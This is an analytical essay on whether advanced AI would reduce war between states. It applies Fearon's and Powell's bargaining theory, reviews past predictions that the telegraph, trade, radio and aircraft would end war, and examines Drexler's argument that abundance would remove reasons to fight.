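# Would Advanced AI Make War Between Powers Less Likely?

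## Why do wars happen when both sides lose by fighting?

Scholars of international relations disagree about whether artificial intelligence would make war between powers more or less likely. A power here means a state, or another actor able to wage large-scale war on its own. Advanced AI means AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans at most cognitive work, including superintelligence, which would far surpass them. Many writers warn of arms races, automated launch decisions and one country suddenly gaining a lead. Others expect advanced AI to make war rarer. It might produce so much wealth that little remains worth fighting over, show rivals each other's true strength, help them make and keep bargains, tie their economies together, or make defence easier than attack.

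Each of these hopes rests on some view of why wars start. Most formal work treats war as a breakdown in bargaining: two sides want something they could divide by agreement, but they fail to agree and fight over it. The political scientist James Fearon gave this approach its standard form in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). He began with the fact that wars keep happening even though they destroy lives and wealth. A war ends with some division of whatever the two sides fought over. If they had agreed on that division beforehand, both would have kept what they lost in the fighting. Even a winner that thinks the war was well worth fighting would have done better to get the same gains without it.

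Some familiar explanations do not solve this puzzle. Anarchy, the scholarly term for the lack of a world government to stop states from attacking each other, does not explain why two governments would fight over a dispute when they could settle it with smaller losses. Even if each side expected to gain more than it lost by fighting, a settlement could have left both better off than war would.

### The bargaining range

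Suppose that two powers, A and B, dispute a territory worth 100 to each of them. If they fight, the winner takes all of it, and A has a 0.6 probability of winning. Whoever wins, A would lose 10 and B would lose 15 from the fighting itself, in the same units. War is therefore worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 to A and 0.4 × 100 − 15 = 25 to B. A should prefer any settlement that gives it more than 50, and B should prefer any that leaves it more than 25, so A must get less than 75. Every division that gives A between 50 and 75 is better than war for both sides.

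This set of divisions is the bargaining range. Its width, 25, equals the combined costs of the war, and this holds in general. If the prize is worth 1, A wins with probability *p*, and the two sides' costs are *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>, the range runs from *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>, so its width is *c*<sub>A</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>. As long as fighting costs something, there are divisions that both sides prefer to war.

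Military strength affects where the range lies, but not whether it exists. If A's chance of winning were 0.8, the range would run from 70 to 95, as wide as before. B would have to concede more, but would still prefer that to fighting. Costs matter only in proportion to the prize, so a state with little to gain from victory has high costs in Fearon's sense even if the fighting would do it little damage.

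Fearon needed three assumptions for this result. First, there is some true probability that A would win, and both sides know that it exists, even if they estimate it differently. Second, neither side likes gambling for its own sake, so each would accept half of the prize for certain instead of a coin toss for all or nothing. Third, the prize can be divided. If the sides dislike risk, the range of deals that both prefer to war is wider.

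To explain a war between rational governments, we have to identify what stopped them from finding a deal they both preferred to war, or from relying on it once they found it. Fearon thought private information and commitment problems were sound explanations. He considered a third, stakes that cannot be divided, logically possible but rarely convincing.

### Private information and the motive to bluff

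Private information is what one side knows about its own strength or resolve and the other cannot verify. If B has a hidden advantage, such as a new weapon, it might put its chance of winning at 0.7 while A still puts its own at 0.6. B then values war at 70 − 15 = 55 and A values it at 50. Together they demand 105 out of a prize of 100, so no division will satisfy both. Uncertainty about resolve can also lead to war, even when the two sides agree about strength, because A may gamble on a demand that B would rather fight than accept.

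A has reason to doubt what B says about its own strength and determination, because B would gain by exaggerating them. On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where the foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Proving a claim can also be difficult, because the evidence may be a military secret. Before the war of 1904, as Fearon recounts, Russian leaders were almost sure that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at even, provided that Japan attacked at once. Japan had the better intelligence service and knew the quality of its untested army, but showing the Russians how it meant to win would have spoiled the plan. Governments are left with signals such as mobilising troops, which are persuasive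 because they raise the risk of war, and a less determined state would not dare to take that risk.

Whether bargaining can guarantee peace depends on what is hidden. In *Causes of War*, a survey of the formal literature, Baliga and Sjöström (2024) distinguish private information about preferences, such as how much a side minds the costs of fighting, from private information about military capabilities. If both sides know the balance of power and only the costs are secret, a mediator can propose dividing what is in dispute in proportion to strength, 60 to 40 in their example. Each side will accept, whatever its costs, because war would bring it the same share on average, minus the costs of fighting. If strength is secret, no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace, because a strong side will settle only for a large share, and a weak side would claim to be strong unless the claim carried some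 risk of war.

However, more information does not always help. Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, pointed out that informational accounts explain long wars badly. After a few years of fighting, both sides usually understand each other's tactics and resolve, but 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years. He also thought that such accounts give a strange picture of the 1930s. Britain kept making concessions while it was unsure what Hitler wanted, and went to war once it was fairly sure and had decided it would rather fight than satisfy him. Such cases are a problem for the view that AI will bring peace by helping rivals understand each other.

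### Promises that nobody can enforce

In a commitment problem, a deal that both sides would prefer to war fails because one side will later gain by breaking it and no court can enforce it. This can happen even when the two sides agree completely about who is stronger and what each wants.

The leading case is preventive war, which a state starts because it expects to be weaker later. On Fearon's account, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown stronger, even if it does not expect the rival to attack. The rising state would gladly promise moderation to avoid a war while it is still weak, but it cannot guarantee that it won't later use its new strength to reopen the bargain. Fearon cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor's judgement that every war between the Great Powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war. A similar problem arises when the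 disputed object is itself a source of power. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands to the Soviet Union, largely because the Finns could not trust Stalin not to use the gain to press for more.

A pre-emptive war is one that a state starts because it thinks it is about to be attacked. It requires a first-strike advantage, meaning that each side is more likely to win if it attacks first. Suppose A and B dispute territory worth 100, and war would cost A 10 and B 15. A wins with probability 0.75 if it strikes first and 0.45 if B does. A can expect 75 − 10 = 65 from attacking, so it will keep the peace only if it gets at least that much. B can expect 55 − 15 = 40 from attacking, so it will keep the peace only if A gets at most 60. No division meets both conditions. Both sides would still rather share the territory than fight over it, but neither can trust the other not to attack first.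 In general, peace breaks down when the gap between A's two probabilities of winning, here 0.30, exceeds the combined costs of war as a share of the prize, here 0.25. Fearon doubted that the advantage is often so large, since Europe's powers had been at peace with the same weapons before July 1914. He thought it more plausible that first-strike advantages narrow the range of divisions both sides prefer to war, which makes a bluff or an error more likely to lead to war.

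Fearon argued that governments can nearly always divide stakes that seem indivisible, by paying money or by linking one issue to another. When they don't, the obstacle is usually domestic politics. In the dispute over the Spanish throne that led to the Franco-Prussian War, nobody proposed that the two candidates take turns. Powell added that even a truly indivisible prize can be awarded by lottery. If A receives the whole territory with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, the lottery is worth 60 to A and 40 to B, compared with 50 and 25 from war, so both sides do better than by fighting. But the loser still has an army and could fight instead of accepting the result. Powell therefore classified indivisible stakes as a commitment problem, which reduces Fearon's three rational explanations for war to two.

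Powell also traced preventive war, pre-emptive war and wars over strategic territory to a common mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power. In his account, two sides divide a stream of benefits over time. Neither can commit to a future division, and each can use force to lock in a share now, though fighting destroys some of the benefits. To keep the peace, the weaker side must offer the stronger side at least as much as it could expect from fighting. The most it can offer is everything it has now, plus any future benefits it will not be able to take back by force. If the weaker side's power is about to grow by more than the benefits that fighting would destroy, that offer is too small, and the stronger side fights while it still has the advantage. Pre-emption fits this pattern because a state that keeps negotiating lets its rival strike first, which would suddenly shift power to the rival.

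In the simple model, peace costs nothing. Powell dropped that assumption as well. Deterring a rival for decades costs money, and a state may eventually decide it would rather fight one war to try to remove the threat than pay for deterrence indefinitely. In 1953, President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of staying ahead of the Soviet Union indefinitely might "drive us to war".

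### Leaders, mistakes and honour

All of this concerns rational governments that act for their whole country. Fearon set aside cases where leaders enjoy the benefits of war while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm, though he thought such cases very important in practice.

Fearon also set aside simple mistakes. Leaders may believe their own rhetoric about the courage of their troops, or two staffs may study the same evidence and disagree because modern war is too complicated to predict. Neither counts as private information, since sharing the facts would not correct the mistake. Fearon suspected that such mistakes matter more than his own theory might suggest. If hidden strength were a common cause of war, governments in a crisis should conclude from a rival's firmness that it is stronger than they had thought. He knew of no clear case of this in the diplomatic record.

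Some aims fit the model less easily. Baliga and Sjöström cite Blattman's argument that pride or ideology can rule out compromise, and Hassner's that disputes over sacred places allow no compromise because each side will accept only complete victory. The example can treat revenge as a negative cost. If A values punishing B at 30, war is worth 80 to A, but B will still concede no more than 75. There is then no bargaining range, even without bluffing or broken promises, because A values the fighting itself.

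### Where the arguments for an AI peace fit

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) collects most of the hopeful arguments before arguing that a race to superintelligence is profoundly dangerous. Its sources include Eric Drexler's 2024 essay on what he calls Paretotopian goal alignment, cited for the claim that scarcity might largely disappear as a cause of conflict. It cites *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, 2025) in support of the arguments about abundance, better judgement and binding commitments. It also cites Sarah Kreps's paper in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), subtitled "How Accelerating AGI Development Could Enhance Strategic Stability". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that performs most cognitive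 tasks at least as well as the most competent humans.

AI-driven growth could make peaceful settlements easier to reach by making disputed territory less valuable. If growth halved the territory's value to both sides and left the costs of war unchanged, A's war value would fall to 20 and B's to 5. Both sides would then do better than war under any division that gave A between 20 and 45 out of 50, a range that covers half of the prize instead of a quarter. With the first-strike advantage described above, no division of a prize of 100 was stable, but with a prize of 50, any division that gives A between 27.5 and 37.5 would be. It is harder to determine whether growth would lower the value of the particular things that powers quarrel over.

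Trade raises the cost of war. If war would also destroy commerce worth 10 to each side, the original bargaining range would widen from 50–75 to 40–85. Like abundance, though, trade enlarges a range that already existed. Neither gives the two sides a reason to believe each other's claims or trust each other's promises. A wider range leaves more room for error, but how much that helps depends on how large the errors are.

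Transparency would reduce private information. If AI could estimate military strength from evidence that both sides accept, or monitor an arms control agreement, the two sides could no longer hold the estimates of 0.6 and 0.7 in the earlier example, and there would again be a range of settlements that both prefer to war. AI advisers less prone to emotion and to the limits of human reasoning would instead reduce the misjudgements that remain when the facts are common knowledge.

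Binding promises would address the commitment problem directly. If a rising power could bind itself not to use its future strength against its rivals, they would have no motive for preventive war against it. If two powers could both bind themselves not to attack, neither would need to fear a first strike. But powers could also bind themselves to carry out threats, and Rendall and colleagues note that this ability to commit would create opportunities for coercive diplomacy.

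Stronger defence lowers the gain from attacking. If A's chance of winning were 0.65 when it struck first and 0.55 when B did, instead of 0.75 and 0.45, both sides would accept any division that gave A between 55 and 70. But a defensive advantage today does little to discourage preventive war by a state that expects its rival to find a way around it.

Writers who expect AI to bring war use the same theory. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's two causes to the period before one state develops superintelligence and finds that both create a significant risk of war, especially commitment problems. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adapts games by Fearon and Powell to a state approaching a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all other actors. That state knows whether it would respect its rival's sovereignty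 once it had that lead, but the rival has to decide whether to attack before then without knowing this. AI may also add to the uncertainty it is supposed to reduce. Rendall and colleagues observe that nobody can count AI capability the way they count planes or missiles, and that different governments are likely to reach different conclusions about how it affects the balance of power. Even if AI revealed every tank and submarine, states could still be unsure of each other's AI capability, which would matter more.

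### Objections to the theory

The bargaining theory is the usual standard for judging these arguments, but it has critics. One objection, which Fearon anticipated, is that anarchy and private information are always present, so they cannot explain why war breaks out in one year and not another. Fearon agreed, but replied that one must first understand how these conditions can lead to war before asking which circumstances, such as a sudden shift in power or a change in the costs of fighting, make them do so.

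In *War Is in the Error Term*, Erik Gartzke argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that what tips a particular crisis into fighting is in effect random. Explaining a single war is then like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. If Gartzke is right, Fearon's theory can at most support claims about how often wars occur, not the claim that AI would have prevented a particular war. A peaceful decade after the arrival of advanced AI would also be weak evidence that AI had kept the peace.

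Others object to the model's simplifications. The standard model assumes two unitary actors, a perfectly divisible prize, no misperception, and a war that ends the game with a single random draw. Baliga and Sjöström list these assumptions and report that researchers have relaxed every one of them, though seldom all at once. Their survey leaves out disputes with no acceptable middle ground, where war wastes nothing that either side would have traded for peace. How many real wars are of this kind is an empirical question. If many are, AI that made bargaining easier would prevent fewer wars than the model implies.

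## What became of earlier predictions that technology would end war?

Between the 1840s and the 2000s, politicians, bankers, inventors and journalists variously predicted that free trade, the telegraph, dynamite, radio, the aeroplane, the internet and global supply chains would bring peace. Sceptics like to quote these forecasts, which seem to weaken the same claim about AI. But some of the quotations are doubtful, and several of the people quoted never predicted the end of war.

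### Messages across borders

The first telegraph cable across the Atlantic opened in August 1858. According to *The Father of the Atlantic Cable*, its first message announced that England and America were "united by telegraph" and quoted a line from the Gospel of Luke about peace on earth. Charles Briggs and Augustus Maverick went further that year, predicting in *The Story of the Telegraph* that old hostilities could not survive once nations had such an instrument for exchanging thoughts. The cable failed within weeks, and engineers did not lay a lasting one until 1866, but the hope persisted. In his history of the cable, Henry Field quoted the American chief justice Salmon Chase as saying that "telegraphs unite" a mankind that oceans divide.

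Britain and the United States have not fought each other since, but the cable had little to do with it. They came closest to war in late 1861, after an American warship seized two Confederate envoys from the British steamer *Trent*. The cable had failed by then, news took well over a week to cross the ocean, and some historians think the delay gave tempers time to cool. Slow news had done harm in 1812, when Congress declared war just as Britain was withdrawing the trade restrictions that Americans most resented. Fast communication could also help a government that wanted a quarrel. In July 1870 Bismarck shortened a telegram about the Prussian king's meeting with the French ambassador so that it read like an insult. He gave it to the press, and France declared war within a week.

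Guglielmo Marconi, the radio pioneer, told Ivan Narodny in *Marconi's Plans for the World* (1912) that the wireless era would make war impossible "because it will make war ridiculous". The quotation is genuine, but Marconi did not explain why war would become ridiculous. He talked at length about his wireless telegraph, but most of his predictions concerned the wireless transmission of power. Niagara would supply energy for mills, railways, heating and even fertilising fields, and governments would own the source and give everyone a certain amount free. If he had a mechanism in mind, it was probably abundance. Afflictor's *The Coming Of The Wireless Era Will Make War Impossible* reproduces a passage in which the writer Tom Vanderbilt sets the remark beside hopes for a borderless internet, as if Marconi had promised peace through communication. Wireless power of that kind never arrived, so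 nobody has tested his prediction. Radio was itself used in war, and Marconi reported in *Device to Supplant News Tickers* (1920) that wartime authorities had commandeered all new wireless inventions since 1914.

Nicholas Negroponte, the director of the MIT Media Laboratory, reportedly predicted that the internet would "bring world peace by breaking down national borders", and that within twenty years children would not know what nationalism was. Alan Kluver, a scholar at the National University of Singapore, traces this claim to a CNN report of 25 November 1997. The wording about world peace reads like a reporter's paraphrase, but Negroponte expressed the same idea in *Being Global*, a talk at the Getty, where he said that access for children and poorer nations would result in "global understanding and peace". After he made a similar case in Eindhoven, the Dutch magazine Computable remarked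 that rival groups of football supporters were using the internet to arrange their next battle. By 2013 he was calling nationalism "the biggest disease on the planet" (Long Now Foundation, 2013), and few people would say that it had disappeared by 2017, when the twenty years ended.

Kluver examined how people used the internet during a crisis. On 1 April 2001 an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter, whose pilot died. Posts on CNN's China forum jumped from about 20 a day to more than 3,600. Many repeated stereotypes, and one urged the United States to bomb China. Hackers in each country attacked hundreds of sites in the other. Chinese users posted American news stories and, when censors removed them, reposted them under altered titles and bylines, but few Americans looked at Chinese sources. The share of Americans who saw China as an adversary or a serious problem rose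 from 61 per cent in a March 2000 poll to 70 per cent in one taken after the crisis. The pollsters seemed surprised that opinion had not hardened more. This is one crisis, and nobody knows how opinion would have moved without the internet.

### Trade and the profits of war

Richard Cobden, who led the campaign against Britain's tariffs on grain, said in a speech in Manchester in January 1846 that free trade would draw people together as gravity draws bodies, "uniting us in the bonds of eternal peace". He was speculating about the world a thousand years in the future, which people who quote him usually omit. He thought that nations able to buy what they wanted would lose their desire for empires and the armies that empires need. In 1854 Britain went to war with Russia, one of its main suppliers of grain, and Cobden opposed the war.

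The British journalist Norman Angell argued in *Europe's Optical Illusion* (1909), enlarged as *The Great Illusion* (1910), that conquest was no longer profitable. He should not be counted among those who wrongly predicted that technology would end war. He reasoned that a conqueror who annexes a province leaves its farms and factories with the people who already own them. If he confiscates them instead, he wrecks the credit and commerce that gave them their value, and because banks lend across frontiers, some of the loss falls on his own country. Angell pointed out that investors paid 96 for powerless Belgium's three per cent bonds and only 82 for powerful Germany's, which they would hardly have done if wealth depended on military strength.

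*The Great Illusion* argued that conquest was unprofitable, but this did not make war impossible. Angell wrote because he thought war quite likely as long as statesmen and voters believed that conquest was profitable, and he did not want Britain to cut its military budget while they did. Some contemporaries were less careful. David Starr Jordan, the first president of Stanford University, declared in 1913 that the great European war would never come. The war that came the next year impoverished winners and losers alike, much as Angell had argued it would, but his hope that argument would change policy in time had failed. The war also showed a limit of his case, which concerns wars fought for gain. A government could accept his whole argument and still attack because it feared that a rival would be stronger in ten years.

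Thomas Friedman, a columnist for *The New York Times*, revived Cobden's argument in *The World Is Flat* (2005). His "Dell theory" held that no two countries in the same major global supply chain, like the one behind Dell's computers, would fight each other while both remained part of it. A country that went to war would lose its place in the chain, and customers would be slow to return. His earlier, half-joking claim that countries with McDonald's restaurants would not fight each other had come into question in 1999, when NATO bombed Yugoslavia. Friedman admitted that supply chains could not guarantee peace, only make governments think harder before they fought. Russia and Ukraine are a possible counterexample. Until 2014 Ukrainian factories built engines for Russian military helicopters, and Russian gas still flowed through Ukraine to Europe for almost three years after the full-scale invasion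 of 2022. It is debatable whether such ties amount to a "major global supply chain", so it is hard to say what would refute the theory. China and Taiwan, Friedman's main example, have not fought since the book appeared.

### Deadlier weapons and the end of surprise

Richard Gatling, who patented his rapid-fire gun in 1862, later wrote that he had hoped it would make armies smaller. In a letter written twelve years after the American Civil War, he recalled watching troops leave Indianapolis in 1861 and return sick or dead, most of the dead having died of disease. He thought a gun that let one man do the work of a hundred would "supersede the necessity of large armies", so fewer men would fall ill. American Heritage, which prints the letter, lists him among the inventors who hoped to discourage fighting by making it more terrible. The letter describes a different aim, though Gatling was recalling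 it long after the event. European states later fought the First World War with machine guns and armies of millions.

Alfred Nobel, the inventor of dynamite, did believe that sufficiently destructive weapons would end war, but his remarks on the subject are often wrongly sourced. Andrews, writing for History.com, quotes an 1890 letter to the peace campaigner Bertha von Suttner in which Nobel supposedly predicted that his factories might end war before her congresses did. Suttner herself remembered it as something he said in conversation in Zurich in 1892, when he told her that civilised nations would recoil and disband their troops once two army corps could annihilate each other in a second. Quotewise's *Alfred Nobel* gives no source for its shorter version, in which dynamite leads to peace sooner than "a thousand world conventions", so that version is best not quoted as his. Nobel also planned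 a peace prize, which he told Suttner about in a letter of January 1893, according to the Nobel Prize organisation's biography, *Bertha von Suttner*. He meant it to run for only thirty years, because he thought that if the system had not changed by then, nothing would save it. Suttner died on 21 June 1914, a week before the assassination at Sarajevo that led to the First World War.

Ivan Bloch, a Warsaw banker and railway financier, made a much more detailed forecast. In six volumes on future war (1898), abridged in English as *Is War Now Impossible?*, he studied how magazine rifles, smokeless powder and modern artillery would affect an attack. He predicted that defenders in trenches would shoot down anyone who crossed open ground, so both armies would dig in and neither could win quickly. The war would drag on until money and food ran out and revolution followed. Bloch thought governments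 could still start such a war, but said that doing so would be suicide. Much of what he predicted happened between 1914 and 1918, including the revolutions. His forecast did not prevent the war because the general staffs of the major powers mostly planned for rapid offensives and a short campaign. In bargaining theory, the costs of war widen the range of acceptable settlements only to the extent that leaders expect those costs.

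In a letter of 21 June 1917, Orville Wright recalled that he and his brother had expected their aeroplane to make further wars "practically impossible". They thought that scouts in the air would see an attack coming, and that no country would start a war it could win only by wearing down an equal opponent. Smithsonian Education's *Flight's Future* reproduces the letter, and Discerning History's *How Airplanes Would Make War Impossible* (2015) locates it in the published edition of the brothers' papers, so the quotation is sound. However, Wright was writing during the First World War about a hope from before it. He also mentions medals that the brothers received from a French peace society, which suggest that others had shared the hope.

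Wright's reasoning combined two of the bargaining theory's causes of war, hidden information and the advantage of striking first. By his account, aircraft had removed much of the secrecy by 1917. "Both sides know exactly what the other is doing", he wrote, and he thought this was why neither could win. The war does not quite refute him, because armies had too few aircraft in August 1914 to deter anyone much. HistoryNet reports that he still told an interviewer in April 1917 that the aeroplane would tend "to make war impossible".

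In March 1909 Wilbur Wright told a newspaper that the airship would always be a messenger and "never a load-carrier", though he admitted that the invention's eventual use was probably the hardest thing to predict. He had not foreseen the bomber, and aircraft became one of the best means of surprise attack, as Japan showed at Pearl Harbor in 1941. In a letter of August 1946, which Mayday Magazine quotes, his brother Orville doubted that even the atomic bomb and the aeroplane together could end war, because ambitious rulers would sacrifice their people for "a little personal fame".

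### July 1914

The outbreak of the First World War is the best single test of the hope that commerce and communication would prevent war, because Europe had plenty of both. Britain was Germany's largest export market in 1913, and Germany supplied nearly half of Russia's imports. Telegraph lines joined all the capitals. On 23 July 1914, almost four weeks after the assassination of the heir to its throne, Austria-Hungary gave Serbia 48 hours to accept a list of demands. Because France and Russia could normally communicate quickly, it had delayed the note until the French president and prime minister were leaving St Petersburg by sea and could not easily confer with their Russian allies.

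From 29 July the German emperor and the Russian tsar, who were cousins, exchanged personal telegrams in English, signed Willy and Nicky. One of them led the tsar to cancel the general mobilisation of his army late on the first evening. Less than a day later his ministers and generals persuaded him to order it again. They argued that war was coming anyway and that a partial mobilisation would disrupt a full one, leaving Russia exposed if Germany attacked. German planners meant to defeat France before Russia was ready, so every day of Russian preparation endangered their plan. Germany gave Russia twelve hours to stop and declared war on 1 August.

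The telegraph could carry an offer or a warning within minutes, but it gave the reader no better reason to believe it. Russia's warning of 21 July failed in Berlin because Russia would have sent the same words if it had been bluffing. The telegraph could do even less about Germany's fear of future weakness. In the spring of 1914 Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, told the foreign secretary that Russia would finish rearming in two or three years and that Germany should fight while it could still win. No message from St Petersburg could have bound Russia to moderation in 1917. Historians still argue about how much this fear moved Germany's leaders, compared with miscalculation and loyalty to Austria-Hungary, but none of these explanations depends on messages having been too slow.

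It is harder to say whether the telegraph made matters worse by shortening the time to think. Stephen Kern, in *The Culture of Time and Space* (1983), and David Nickles, in *Under the Wire* (2003), both argue that it put diplomats under pressure they handled badly. A twelve-hour ultimatum between distant capitals makes sense only if messages arrive almost at once. On 30 July 1914 Vienna received telegrams from the German chancellor urging restraint and others from Moltke urging mobilisation, and the Austrian foreign minister asked who was in charge in Berlin. But the governments had most of July to reflect, and Austria-Hungary spent it preparing its demands. The rush of the last week owed at least as much to railway timetables and war plans as to the telegraph, although the generals needed the telegraph to mobilise so fast.

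Trade also failed to prevent war, but for a different reason. British financiers pressed the government to stay neutral, and the London Stock Exchange closed on 31 July. On 3 August the foreign secretary, Edward Grey, told Parliament that Britain would suffer terribly whether it fought or not, since commerce with the continent would stop in either case, and that joining the war would add only a little to the loss. His reasoning shows a limit to the simple argument that trade prevents war, because the fear of losing trade restrains a government only to the extent that staying out would save that trade. Once its trading partners are fighting each other, staying out may not save much.

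### Mobile phones and violence within states

More recent research measures the effect of communication on violence directly, though mostly inside countries. In *Technology and Collective Action*, Pierskalla and Hollenbach (2013) divided Africa into 10,674 squares of about 55 by 55 kilometres. They recorded which squares had mobile-phone coverage in 2007 (37 per cent) and which saw organised violence with at least one death in 2008 (3.3 per cent). After controlling for prior conflict, income, population, terrain and distance from the capital, they found that violence was significantly more likely where there was coverage. They attribute this to phones making it easier for rebels to recruit and monitor people who would rather let others take the risks, and to coordinate attacks across long distances.

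Phone companies do not choose their sites at random, so Pierskalla and Hollenbach tried two further methods. They used differences in the quality of regulation and in market competition to predict coverage, and they followed the squares over three years. Both methods showed an effect in the same direction, but both leave some doubt. Good regulation may accompany good government, which could itself affect violence, and coverage grew only from 37 to 38 per cent between 2007 and 2008, which leaves few changes to study. Phones might also help journalists report violence that would otherwise go unrecorded, but this should have made the effect stronger far from the capital, and it was weaker there.

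In Iraq, by contrast, Jacob Shapiro and Nils Weidmann found fewer successful insurgent attacks after the mobile network expanded, because American and Iraqi forces could listen in and residents could report insurgents more safely. Pierskalla and Hollenbach discuss their working paper. Studies of broadcasting also reach different results. Radio propaganda increased killings in Rwanda in 1994, while wide access to mass media elsewhere seems to have helped governments discourage rebellion. The effect apparently depends on which side the new channel helps to organise. These findings have little bearing on war between powers, whose armies could already coordinate before mobile phones existed, but they count against the assumption behind the predictions of Briggs, Maverick and Negroponte that people who communicate more easily will use the ability to make peace.

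### Does past failure count against AI?

These failed predictions are a poor sample for judging the hopes for AI, because writers collect them for having failed. Marconi's is memorable because war came two years later. Pessimistic forecasts have failed too. In the 1930s, many experts expected bombing to destroy the great cities and break whole nations within weeks of the next war's start. A fair test would gather forecasts of both kinds before anyone knew the outcome, and no such collection seems to exist.

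The failures also refute the claim that technology would make war impossible, but a single war is only weak evidence against the claim at issue here, that technology can make war less likely. Suppose, for illustration, that the telegraph had halved the yearly chance of a war between great powers, from 4 per cent to 2. Over the 48 years from the lasting Atlantic cable to 1914, the chance of at least one such war would have fallen from 86 to 62 per cent. A war would still have been more likely than not, and people would still have mocked the telegraph's admirers when it came.

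Nuclear weapons may even count as a success for this tradition of prediction. They come close to the weapons Nobel imagined, with which two army corps could destroy each other in a second. No two nuclear powers have fought an all-out war since 1945, although India and Pakistan have fought limited ones. If fear of the bomb explains this, Nobel was right that a sufficiently destructive weapon could deter war, but wrong to expect it of dynamite. Dynamite made war more destructive, but governments could still imagine winning.

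Proponents of an AI peace can argue that AI differs from earlier inventions. The telegraph moved messages and free trade moved goods, whereas AI might advise decision-makers, check a rival's claims, or help enforce its promises. The point has some force, but it does not cover every argument for an AI peace. Those who expect abundance or deeper trade to keep the peace rely on mechanisms that Marconi and Cobden would have recognised, and those who expect transparency to do it argue much as Orville Wright did, so the record of earlier predictions bears directly on their arguments. That record is much weaker evidence about machines that make promises binding, since none of the earlier inventions was supposed to do that. In July 1914 an AI that only translated and delivered telegrams faster would have changed little. To make a large difference, it would have had to show German leaders that Russia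 was not bluffing and assure them that a rearmed Russia would keep its agreements in 1917.

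## Would abundance remove the reasons to fight?

Marconi never explained why free power from Niagara would make war ridiculous, but Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early writing on nanotechnology, has since made an argument that Marconi could have used. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, a talk in London, Drexler (2018) asked what would happen to rivalry if AI expanded humanity's resources a thousandfold. He thought each power would then care far more about getting a share than about enlarging it, so fighting over resources would look foolish. "Paretotopian" combines "utopia" with "Pareto improvement", economists' term for a change that makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off.

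### A share of a thousandfold gain

Drexler starts with two parties, A and B, who divide one unit of resources equally. While the total stays fixed, whatever one gains the other loses. If the total grows by half, both can gain, but if A greedily took 90 per cent, B would have only 0.15, less than a third of what it began with. If the total grew a thousandfold and A again took 90 per cent, B would have 100, two hundred times its original holding.

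Trying to take nearly everything would also provoke resistance. Drexler argued that "greed brings risk" and concluded that each party does best to aim for a division the others consider reasonably fair. He expected that fighting over resources in the South China Sea would seem absurd to people who foresaw such wealth.

Drexler's 2024 essay *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* gives 3.5 per cent a year as the usual growth rate of the world economy. At that rate, a thousandfold expansion takes about 200 years, and no government plans that far ahead. Drexler claims that AI could bring such an expansion within the period leaders consider when making decisions, provided they understand this beforehand. In 2018 he thought serious policy discussion had no room for such ideas. He proposed that experts outside government draft agreements in advance, which officials could take up once events had discredited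 their old assumptions.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect that the United States and China will by default compete for a greater share of the world's resources, perhaps by sabotaging each other. But if cooperation helped the world get safely through explosive AI progress, a smaller share of the result could be worth more to either country than what it could expect from winning the contest. They note that technology added about 1 per cent a year to average incomes over the last century, enough to multiply them by 2.7, and that AI and robot labour could add far more. They also warn that the gains might go to only a few people.

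### When growth changes the decision

Whether wealth makes war less attractive depends on how much an already rich power values extra wealth. In his talk, Drexler measured value by the logarithm of resources, so every doubling is worth the same, whether from 1 to 2 or from 500 to 1,000. Economists often make this assumption, but it does not support his conclusion by itself.

Suppose two powers each hold 50 out of a total of 100 and value what they hold on a logarithmic scale. If one of them went to war, it would have all 100 if it won and 10 if it lost. The 10, perhaps from reserves abroad, is needed because on that scale having nothing is infinitely bad. If the power's chance of winning is *p*, it should prefer war when *p* log 100 + (1 − *p*) log 10 is greater than log 50, which means *p* must exceed log 5 / log 10, or about 70 per cent. If the total grew to 10,000 with the same shares,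 the power would have 5,000 in peace, 10,000 after victory and 1,000 after defeat. The threshold would still be about 70 per cent, because only the ratios between the outcomes matter.

Drexler's diagrams make it easy to miss that growth does not reduce the gain from taking a larger share. On a natural logarithmic scale, thousandfold growth with equal shares raises the value of A's holding by 6.9. Taking 90 per cent instead of half adds another 0.59, the same amount as without growth, though it looks small beside 6.9. If A will get the 6.9 whether or not it fights, the prospect of that growth is no reason to keep the peace.

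Drexler concedes the point about logarithms in a footnote to the 2024 essay. He compares someone whose income could double from $100,000 to $200,000 with someone choosing between $100 million and $200 million. A logarithmic formula gives both doublings the same value, but most people would want the first much more. He concludes that the formula is unrealistic over such a wide range, and that we should judge future outcomes from today's position.

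People might care less about the second doubling because they would already have nearly everything they wanted. If so, the effect should last. Or they might care less because $100 million looks enormous to someone who earns $100,000. The effect could then fade as people got used to their wealth, and a government whose resources had grown from 50 to 5,000 would want to double them as much as it did when it had 50. Drexler says that his argument needs a single decision about one large leap, and that a series of small steps would be different.

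The table shows how the answer changes with the assumptions, including a case in which powers dislike risk more than the logarithm implies. Economists measure this dislike with an index of relative risk aversion, which is 1 for the logarithm. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that American federal guidelines for cost-benefit analysis use 1.4.

| Assumption | Chance of winning above which war is preferred, total of 100 | The same, total of 10,000 |
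|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic value, loser keeps a tenth of the total | 70% | 70% |
| Logarithmic value, loser keeps 10 before growth and 50 after it | 70% | 87% |
| Index of 1.4, loser keeps a tenth of the total | 79% | 79% |
| Index of 1.4, loser keeps 10 before growth and 50 after it | 79% | 96% |
| Logarithmic value up to 5,000 and no value beyond, loser keeps a tenth of the total | 70% | war is never preferred |

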